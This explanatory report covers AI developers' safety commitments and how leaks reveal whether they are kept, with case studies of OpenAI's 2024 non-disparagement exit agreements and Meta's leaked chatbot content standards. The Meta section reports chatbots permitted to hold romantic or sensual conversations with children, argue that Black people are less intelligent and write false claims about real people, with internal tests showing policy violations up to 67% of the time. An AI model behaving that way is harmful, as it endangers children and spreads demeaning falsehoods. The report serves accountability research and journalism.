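# Which AI Safety Commitments Leaks Expose and Which They Rarely Reach

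## What AI developers have promised and what counts as a leak

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by a company that builds AI models, specific enough that the company's later conduct could break it. Since 2023, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have made many such commitments, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft and let staff raise concerns. Some of these promises now have the force of law. Outsiders still have few ways to find out whether a developer keeps its commitments. One is a leak, an unauthorised disclosure of internal documents or information to the press or the public.

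Checking whether a developer has kept a promise is hard because the developer writes the promise, holds nearly all the evidence about its own conduct, and usually also writes the account of how well it did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point for each one that a company's own published material showed it had met. The average score was 53%. On the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the search found no adequate public documentation, so a company with excellent security would still score zero if it published nothing about it. For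 the most part, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor them.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades leading developers twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index has the same weakness, because the institute could not independently verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were true. It could not assess spending on protecting model weights at all.

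These two projects handle leaks in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues excluded leaked information and press reports because they considered scoring fairer when companies control their own scores through what they publish. The institute accepted news reports and credits investigative journalism with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. Excluding leaks and press reports makes companies comparable, but researchers then cannot detect false claims in what a company publishes. News reports can expose such claims, but only if someone discloses the information.

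### What a safety framework contains

A developer's most detailed promises about severe risks are usually in its safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for these risks and which safeguards and security measures it applies at each level of risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks have different names (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework), but most share an if-then structure.

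The developer first names a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous without new protections. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The developer then runs evaluations to test whether a model is near the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the developer must have security strong enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, and safeguards on use, such as limits on who can access the model or what it will answer. If the developer cannot provide these, it must withhold the model from release or, under stronger versions of the commitment, stop developing it.

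METR found nine common elements across twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, the timing of evaluations and conditions for holding back a release each appear in nine. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. This is a serious gap, because a test that doesn't do so can make a dangerous model appear to fall below the threshold. The counts date from December 2025, and several developers have revised their frameworks since.

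*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that this standard is severe for a young field, and they graded the companies' documents, not their conduct. They also found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. A leak cannot prove that a company broke a commitment if the wording allows it to either act or not act.

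### Where the promises come from

The White House secured the first large set of voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the signatories committed to test security internally and externally before release, partly through independent experts, and to invest in protecting unreleased model weights. JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* gives the July wording on security in more detail.

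In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, requires each signatory to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, the signatory must not develop or deploy the model. However, companies may change their approach if they explain the change publicly. They may also withhold details of implementation if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

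Both sets of promises were voluntary. California changed that for the largest developers on 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires them to write, publish and comply with a framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as one.

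The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Most large developers use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026).

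These laws increase what officials can see much more than what the public can see. Under SB 53, a developer sends a state office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and it may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the state trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. Critics say the verification is missing. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.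 If ARI is right, the law relies on leaks in practice, although legislators did not design it to. California's government has since moved towards the critics' position. Its November 2026 recommendations, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set the baseline standards and require independent testing, but they are not yet law.

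### Seven kinds of commitment

Safety frameworks hold only part of what developers have promised. Sorted by subject, the promises fall into seven kinds.

| Kind of commitment | Example | Place in safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What models may say | Anthropic publishes specifications of how its models should behave (Future of Life Institute) | Mostly outside, except for help with severe harms such as weapons |
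| Staff terms and freedom to raise concerns | OpenAI publishes a whistleblowing policy (Future of Life Institute) | Mostly outside |
| Contracts | Anthropic sets limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute) | Outside |
| Resources for safety work | The Seoul signatories promise "sufficient resources" for carrying out their commitments (AGORA) | Outside as a rule; not among the nine common elements |
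| Evaluations and their results | OpenAI does not deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks (METR) | Inside, at the core |
| Security of model weights | The signatories of July 2023 restrict access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs require it (JD Supra) | Inside, in eleven of twelve |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI requires safeguards during development for a model at its "Critical" threshold, whatever its release plans (METR) | Inside, but unevenly |

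Safety frameworks overlap with developers' other commitments. Cohere's framework covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, which most developers would leave to their rules on what a model may say. A staff policy on raising concerns can also cover violations of the framework. The Seoul text, however, contains no whistleblower protection, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes, although most comparable laws and codes do. A good policy also does not guarantee good practice. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company.

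When a developer limits the use of its system by contract, even the developer may not know whether those limits held. The institute recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, faced questions about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use broke none of the company's limits because a human had kept the final decision. The promise of "sufficient" resources has a different weakness. It states no amount, so a developer could cut its safety staff by half and still call the remainder sufficient. A promise of a specific amount would be far easier to break, and a breach would be far easier to detect.

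Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release, is the newest of the seven subjects. SB 53 requires large developers to address it in their frameworks, and Google DeepMind has added it to its own framework. Companies appear to do less in practice. Of the nine companies in the index, only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it said outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use.

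### Leaks and their neighbours

Internal information reaches the public by several routes, and the route affects how much people should believe it. Suppose an executive sends an email approving a model's release before its safety tests have finished.

If an employee gives that email to a reporter, who sees or publishes the text itself, this is a document leak. Readers can weigh the exact words, and the company can confirm or deny that they are genuine. But readers don't see the rest of the correspondence, because the leaker chose which email to pass on. If several employees instead describe the email to a reporter without showing it, and the reporter withholds their names, this is a source account. Readers then depend on the outlet's care, the sources' memory and motives, and whether the sources saw the email or only heard about it. A source account can still include things that no document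 records, such as what people said in a meeting.

The company might also put the email online by mistake, through an unsecured folder or a careless upload. The origin of an accidental exposure is seldom in doubt because the material comes from the company's own systems, and nobody selected it to make a point. A court, regulator or legislature might instead force the email's release, which is a compelled disclosure. The company then has legal reasons not to tamper with the email, but the public sees only material related to the lawsuit or inquiry. Finally, a former employee might describe the email under their own name, to a journalist or before a legislature. This on-the-record testimony lets others question the speaker and examine their record, but it also exposes the speaker to retaliation.

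Only document leaks and source accounts are leaks in the strict sense. The other three are useful for comparison and sometimes confirm a leak months or years later. A confidential report to a regulator, which whistleblower laws protect, is also not a leak unless its contents become public.

### From a disclosure to a broken promise

Even an authentic document may prove less than it seems to, because a leak can show a written rule, a decision or act, or the actual state of a safeguard. If a company has promised to restrict access to unreleased weights, a leaked security policy would show its rule on who may have access. A leaked message granting an exception to a team that didn't need access would show an act. Neither would show how many people could actually copy the weights on a given day. An outsider would need access logs or security test results to find that out, and the skill to read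 them, and the answer might be out of date a week later.

What a leak must show to prove a breach depends on the promise. If a company has said that its staff may speak freely, a contract clause that forbids criticism breaks that promise, whether or not anyone enforces it. A company breaks a promise to test a model before release only if it releases the model untested, so a leak must show that it did. Whether a company has kept a promise that its safeguards will be strong enough depends on how strong they actually are, and a leaked rule, however strict or lax, is at best indirect evidence of that.

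To judge a developer by a leak, a reader needs to know what the developer promised and whether the leak contains the original text or someone's description of it. The reader also needs to know how the material was authenticated, whether by the company's own confirmation, a second outlet or a later court filing, and what remains undisclosed, such as the reply to an email, the final version of a draft or the test results behind a decision. Only then can the reader say whether the leak proved a breach, made one likely or merely embarrassed the company. Press coverage tends not to separate these questions, but a document can be genuine and damaging and still be consistent with every promise the company made.

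Developers' promises also change, often publicly. For the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company scored above C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic had replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The grades deserve some caution, because Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute that publishes the index has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share that concern. The weakened pledges, however,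 are documented in published texts that anyone can compare, and Stelling and colleagues had already found in 2025 that some commitments had weakened without clear justification.

A developer that revises a promise before acting against it has not broken it, even if the new version is much weaker. SB 53 allows such revisions, but a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For up to a month, the framework on the company's website may not be the one its staff are following, and a leak from that period could look like evidence of a breach when it shows only an unpublished revision. A later, weaker version does not excuse earlier conduct. If a company released a model in 2025, the pledge that counts is the one in force on the day of release.

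## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

In May 2024, journalists obtained a contract in which OpenAI forbade departing staff to criticise the company. Within a week, OpenAI had apologised for the contract and begun to withdraw it.

The first sign came on 11 May, when Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He had spent two years on the company's governance and safety teams and had announced his resignation in April. He said the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued that equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Kokotajlo wrote under his own name, so his comment was testimony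 and not yet a leak.

The agreement leaked six days later, when Piper (2024) reported having seen it in a story for the news site Vox, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. The agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who declined to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity.

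After publication, a spokesperson said OpenAI had "never canceled" anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When Piper put that to the spokesperson, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He wrote that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", that the company had never used it, and that he had not known about it but should have. Four days later, Vox published the documents.

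### How the agreement worked

OpenAI, then worth about $80 billion, paid its staff largely in equity. Equity "vests" when an employee has worked long enough to own it, and employees tend to think of vested equity as salary already paid. But a letter in OpenAI's termination papers required departing employees with vested units (the company's term for these holdings) to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain" them. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue a former employer, but OpenAI's also contained the ban on criticism and the duty of secrecy.

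A contract normally requires each side to give something, so a company would usually have to pay for a departing employee's silence. OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned. Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law, and one called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl, quotes the agreements' main clauses. Signers agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and to make no disparaging statements "reasonably calculated" to harm OpenAI's reputation. They also accepted unlimited liability for any damages a breach might cause the company. Even with the text public, readers disagreed about parts of it. The post at first interpreted a clause on interference with OpenAI's business relationships as banning anything that might damage the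 company's finances. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause only prohibited stealing those relationships, and the post's authors conceded that they were not confident he was wrong.

Secrecy made the agreement more effective because departing employees could not find out from earlier leavers what the papers contained or whether anyone had refused to sign. They also had little time to find out. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, despite the 60 days in the letter. One employee asked for another week to get legal advice, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and learned by email that not signing "could impact your equity".

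OpenAI claimed authority for all this under the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles its equity. Those papers repeated the 60-day rule. They also allowed the company, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and to decide who could take part in tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. Without tender offers, the equity is very hard to sell.

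When one former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his equity. Instead, it threatened in new documents to make him ineligible for future tender offers if he did not sign. He would still own his units but would have no way of selling them.

### What the signatures proved

The incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, have three signatures, all Altman's. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, signed the separation letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disclosure agreement.

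These documents contradict Altman's statement of 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". Papers he had signed allowed the company to cancel vested equity. The spokesperson's assurance that OpenAI would not cancel equity over a refusal to sign may have been a sincere promise for the future, but it was wrong about the policy until then, because OpenAI had been threatening in writing to cancel the equity of people who refused.

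Altman's claim that he had not known about the clauses is harder to judge. His signature does not prove that he knew, because chief executives sometimes sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and Vox reported no message in which he discussed the clauses. AIWI treats the signatures as evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, were aware of the provisions. Vox wrote more cautiously that the documents "complicate" his claim. When its reporter asked how the clauses could have entered the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI apologised for the distress it had caused and did not directly answer.

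The evidence against Kwon is stronger. In a message to staff that also leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But the letter Kwon had signed states the threat in one plain sentence.

The leak did not disprove OpenAI's central defence, that it never took back anyone's vested equity. The papers show that the company had the power to cancel vested units and the emails show that it threatened to, but Vox produced no case in which it had done so. Piper's story reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity in order to leave without signing. OpenAI contacted him within three hours of publication, according to AIWI. It then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Both accounts can be true if Kokotajlo had every reason to expect a forfeiture that the company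 never carried out.

It is less certain whether OpenAI ever excluded anyone from a tender offer. Vox asked about people who had refused to sign, but an OpenAI spokesperson answered that former employees had "historically" been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked.

The agreements also probably didn't break an earlier safety commitment. Piper compared them with OpenAI's mission and its executives' talk of transparency and outside input, but these statements are too general for a contract to break. OpenAI did not publish its policy on raising concerns until October 2024. The leak did disprove part of the company's account of its terms, and it pushed OpenAI to make promises specific enough to check.

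### What OpenAI changed

On 23 May OpenAI confirmed that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees from their non-disparagement terms, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It also promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

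OpenAI released former staff less consistently than its announcement suggested. Some received an email that released them from the clause, while others were told only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker because a company can change its intentions. One recipient noticed that the email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and wrote back to ask for permission to disclose the release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. The estimate is rough, since three people whom the post first named as possible signers replied that they had never signed. Vox also pointed out that OpenAI had not committed to keeping tender offers open to people who refused to sign or who criticised the company.

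Anthropic's standard severance agreement had a similar non-disparagement clause. In July 2024, after public discussion of the clause, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing such clauses since 1 June and would not enforce existing ones.

On 1 July, whistleblowers who had filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, wrote to its chair to urge swift action, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They were concerned about staff who wanted to report to the authorities, rather than those who wanted to criticise the company in public. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made employees waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation, as Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged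 restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported.

Both agencies received the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, so there is little doubt that it is authentic, but its contents are allegations. In his own letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and for the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested OpenAI's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. According to AIWI's case history, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

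OpenAI's written terms had changed a good deal by 2026. The policy OpenAI (2026) introduced on 12 January lets staff report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate. The concerns staff may raise include failure to comply with OpenAI's safety framework. The same policy gives media leaks as an example of misconduct. Only its appendix for the European Union mentions limited circumstances in which the law may protect someone who goes to the press.

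When OpenAI (2026) announced the policy, it said that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quoted a lawyer who said that California's whistleblower law does not cover disclosures to the press or to private groups. A former employee on the standard terms can therefore criticise OpenAI and take evidence of a violation to a regulator, but takes a legal risk by giving that evidence to a reporter.

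AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive published by any leading developer. The policy is 13 pages long, up from three in 2024, and at least partly meets eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations to the company. But AIWI could not establish that staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation beyond what statutes already protect. AIWI also found no clear guarantee that the compliance team, which reviews reports, is independent of executives.

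In December 2025, OpenAI also stopped making new staff wait six months for their first equity to vest, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). People who leave early will now own equity too, so a company that controls when they can sell it has some leverage over them.

### Why the leak was so conclusive

This leak settled more than most leaks about AI developers have. Everyone who left OpenAI received exit papers, so hundreds of people may have held copies, and the company would have struggled to work out who had shared theirs. Former employees also had money at stake. Several of them supplied documents, and by comparing these, Vox discovered the seven-day deadlines and the switch to tender offers.

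Lawyers could say how unusual the terms were, but readers needed no technical knowledge to see that employees had to sign to keep their equity. There was also little room to dispute that the documents were real, because they bore the signatures of named executives and Altman had acknowledged the provision four days before Vox published them. Most importantly, the contract was itself the conduct at issue. A reporter needed only the contract and the accompanying letter to show that OpenAI made departing staff choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company.

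Even so, the terms stayed secret for years. OpenAI had used non-disparagement terms since at least 2017 and, by Kwon's account, the equity provision since 2019, so wide circulation was evidently not enough to produce a leak. The story broke soon after one person, Kokotajlo, refused to sign and could therefore talk about the agreement without breaching it. AIWI cautions that Piper has not confirmed that his comment prompted the reporting, although the first Vox story mentions his case.

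### A brake on other disclosures

The exit agreements also matter because they kept information from coming out. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that, since signers could not mention the agreement, outsiders could easily take their silence to mean that they had no serious criticisms. Some of the possible signers had gone on to test models for safety or advise governments on AI, so their opinions of OpenAI were worth having. The damages clause covered breaches of confidentiality as well as disparagement, so signing also increased the financial risk of leaking.

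It is unclear how much criticism the ban prevented. One signer, who later worked at METR, replied to the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that they had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. In their experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements silenced people more, because they cover anything an employee has seen at work. A non-disparagement clause adds a further restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. The signer also described informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate on research. This is one person's account, and former staff who were more afraid would have been less likely to reply.

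After OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement terms, they could say publicly that they distrusted the company, but most of the internal evidence for that distrust was still confidential. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms and not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. The signatories made few specific allegations, as Platformer noted in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had never signed the exit agreement, but he had written in May that he was still under the confidentiality obligations he accepted when he joined.

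## Meta's rules for chatbot replies, 2025

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the rules were genuine and withdrew those passages. Unlike OpenAI's exit agreement, a rule about chatbots causes harm through what the chatbots then say, and a reporter cannot learn that from the rule alone.

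### What the standards allowed and forbade

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", had more than 200 pages. It defined which outputs Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's assistant, Meta AI, and its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Reuters saw the document and quoted many passages in its story, which Global News published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

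Rules like these matter because developers commonly train chatbots on human judgements. People grade sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they approve and less of what they reject. A contractor who follows a lax rule has no reason to reject a reply that the rule permits, so the model may never learn to avoid it. However, the rule doesn't make the model produce such replies. Meta similarly noted in its document that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

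The standards permitted romantic or sensual conversation with children and remarks about a child's attractiveness. They forbade language that presented a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta's rules banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people because of a protected characteristic, such as race. Under that exception, Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

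Reuters also reported that chatbots were allowed to generate false medical information. In the story's example, Meta AI could write an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the claim was untrue. However, the standards barred the assistant from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend".

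Evelyn Douek, who studies tech companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would permit some of this material, including the passage on race. She said that a platform letting a user post something offensive is morally and technically different from a company's own product writing it, though the law had not yet settled what follows from that difference.

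### Meta's reply

Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, and Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children before the story appeared. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the company should never have allowed such conversations and called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to provide the updated document. The public therefore could not confirm that Meta had removed the passages or see what had replaced them.

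"Erroneous" could describe a stray example that nobody noticed in a very long document, or a decision that the company later regretted. A stray example is less likely, because the document used an age to separate acceptable from unacceptable remarks about children, which suggests that somebody had thought about where the limit should be. It is less clear whether the senior staff who approved the document had read those pages, just as Altman's signature does not prove that he had read OpenAI's equity clauses.

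Stone also said that Meta had "clear policies" against content that sexualises children and against sexualised role play between adults and minors. If so, Meta had two inconsistent sets of rules, and the people training its chatbots were working from the laxer one. But Stone described the stricter policies only after Reuters had obtained the document, so his description does not count as an earlier promise.

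Meta's minimum age gives a firmer basis for comparison. The company says that children under 13 may not use its platforms, but Senator Edward Markey (2025) pointed out in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the standards contained repeated examples of chatbots talking to children. Meta may need rules for children who lie about their age, but those rules should have been the strictest in the document.

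Two years earlier, in September 2023, Markey had urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots and asked whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on younger users. Kevin Martin, a Meta vice president, replied that it was "imperative" to build models on data from teenagers as well as adults. According to Markey, Meta ignored the question about research.

The leak did more to discredit Meta's account of its policies than to prove that it broke a commitment. General assurances that a product is safe for young people are usually too vague for a single rule to contradict, and a minimum age is mainly a condition the company sets for its users. If Meta had published a specific promise that its chatbots would never flirt with minors, the approved rule would have shown that the company was not trying to keep it.

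### From a rule to a chatbot's behaviour

Before the leak in August 2025, The Wall Street Journal had found that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role play with teenagers, and Fast Company had found that some of the company's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. Readers could take such conversations for malfunctions or for the work of users who had bypassed the safeguards. The leak made both explanations much less plausible, because it showed that Meta's rules had permitted at least some of these conversations.

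The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* that internal documents like these are among the best available guides to how a system can be expected to behave. They are a good guide to what a developer will tolerate, but Meta's standards contained no figures on how many minors had "sensual" chats or how often a chatbot began one. Stone acknowledged that Meta had enforced its restrictions inconsistently, so the chatbots could have behaved better or worse than the standards suggest.

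Markey's questions to Meta show how much was still unknown. He asked for a copy of the standards and an explanation of how examples were added to them. He asked whether red teamers (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) used the document. He also asked whether a chatbot would stop or flag a conversation if a user said they were under 13.

Outsiders could investigate some of this themselves, since anyone can open an account and talk to a released chatbot. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, did so. Its *Meta AI Companions Unsafe for Kids* reported that Meta AI's safety systems failed when teenagers were most vulnerable, and that the chatbot took part in planning dangerous activities. Tests like these show that a failure is possible, but only Meta has the logs needed to measure how common it is.

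Another set of internal documents, reviewed by WIRED, showed that Meta had been testing competitors' chatbots. According to The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI*, contractors opened fake accounts with birthdates that made the users under 18, then asked the chatbots about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In one round in August 2025, the month of the Reuters story, they sent more than 45,000 prompts and copied the answers into spreadsheets. Meta called this standard safety testing and said it had not trained its models on the answers. The documents show that Meta could test chatbots for risks to minors on a large scale, but not what it did with the answers or how its own chatbots performed.

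### Test results in a New Mexico court

Results for Meta's own chatbots came out through a lawsuit about Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had filed it against Meta in December 2023, twenty months before the leak. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) lists the main allegations as deceptive claims about safety, algorithms that steered minors towards harm, ineffective age checks and addictive design. The list does not include chatbots, but internal material about them became part of the evidence.

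Some of it became public shortly before the trial. In court records, the state alleged that executives had weakened protections for minors who used chatbots, which Meta disputed. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters* reported that the state cited internal communications to allege that Zuckerberg had favoured a less restrictive approach and had at first opposed parental controls. If that is true, the permissive rules were part of a wider policy and not an isolated drafting error. However, these claims came from one side in a lawsuit, and the state chose which messages to cite.

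The trial began on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported figures from Meta's internal tests, which Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University (NYU), cited as an expert witness for the state. In the tests, the chatbots violated Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

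That number is a maximum failure rate, so it does not describe the chatbots' average performance. It also comes from tests, and companies usually write test prompts to provoke bad replies. A model that fails on two-thirds of such prompts has a serious weakness, but the result does not show that anything close to two-thirds of teenagers' conversations went wrong.

It also matters whether Meta released the product. NYU's headline presents the result as a finding about Meta's chatbots in general, while Axios' headline refers to an unreleased product. If Meta held the product back because it failed the test, the testing worked as intended. The figure would count against Meta if the company released the product without fixing it, or if released chatbots had the same weakness.

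Whether a reply counts as a violation also depends on the policy the testers applied. In August 2025, Meta's standards still permitted romantic conversation with children. A tester who applied those standards would have passed replies that most parents would consider dangerous and that would have failed under a stricter policy, so the true failure rate would be higher than the reported one. The leaked document therefore helps readers interpret the court evidence, because it shows how lax Meta's definition of acceptable behaviour had once been.

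The compelled disclosure included a measurement of the chatbots' behaviour, which the leak had lacked. It also took much longer than the leak and happened because a state was already suing Meta over something else.

### Letters, product changes and court orders

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and a bipartisan group in Congress quickly demanded that Meta release its internal documents and explain who had approved the rules, as Fox News' *Meta AI docs exposed* reported. Markey, a Democrat, wrote to Meta on 8 September and gave it three weeks to answer. He again urged the company to bar minors from its chatbots.

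According to Particle.news' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures*, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warning that they would hold the companies accountable if their products harmed children. The attorneys general singled out Meta in the letter because of the reporting by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal.

After the criticism, Meta added rules for teenagers' use of chatbots and strengthened its age checks, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta temporarily blocked teenagers worldwide from its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, while it built new parental controls. The block covered users who had given a teenager's birthdate and those Meta's software classified as teenagers. They could still use the general assistant, Meta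 AI.

The leak caused the first change, since Meta removed the passages on children when Reuters asked about them. The leak's effect on the later changes is harder to isolate because, by the time Meta blocked teenagers from its AI characters, it was also facing damaging court records and an imminent trial.

In March 2026, the New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million in all. After a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for young people's treatment. Little of this $942 million can be attributed to chatbots, given what the state sued over.

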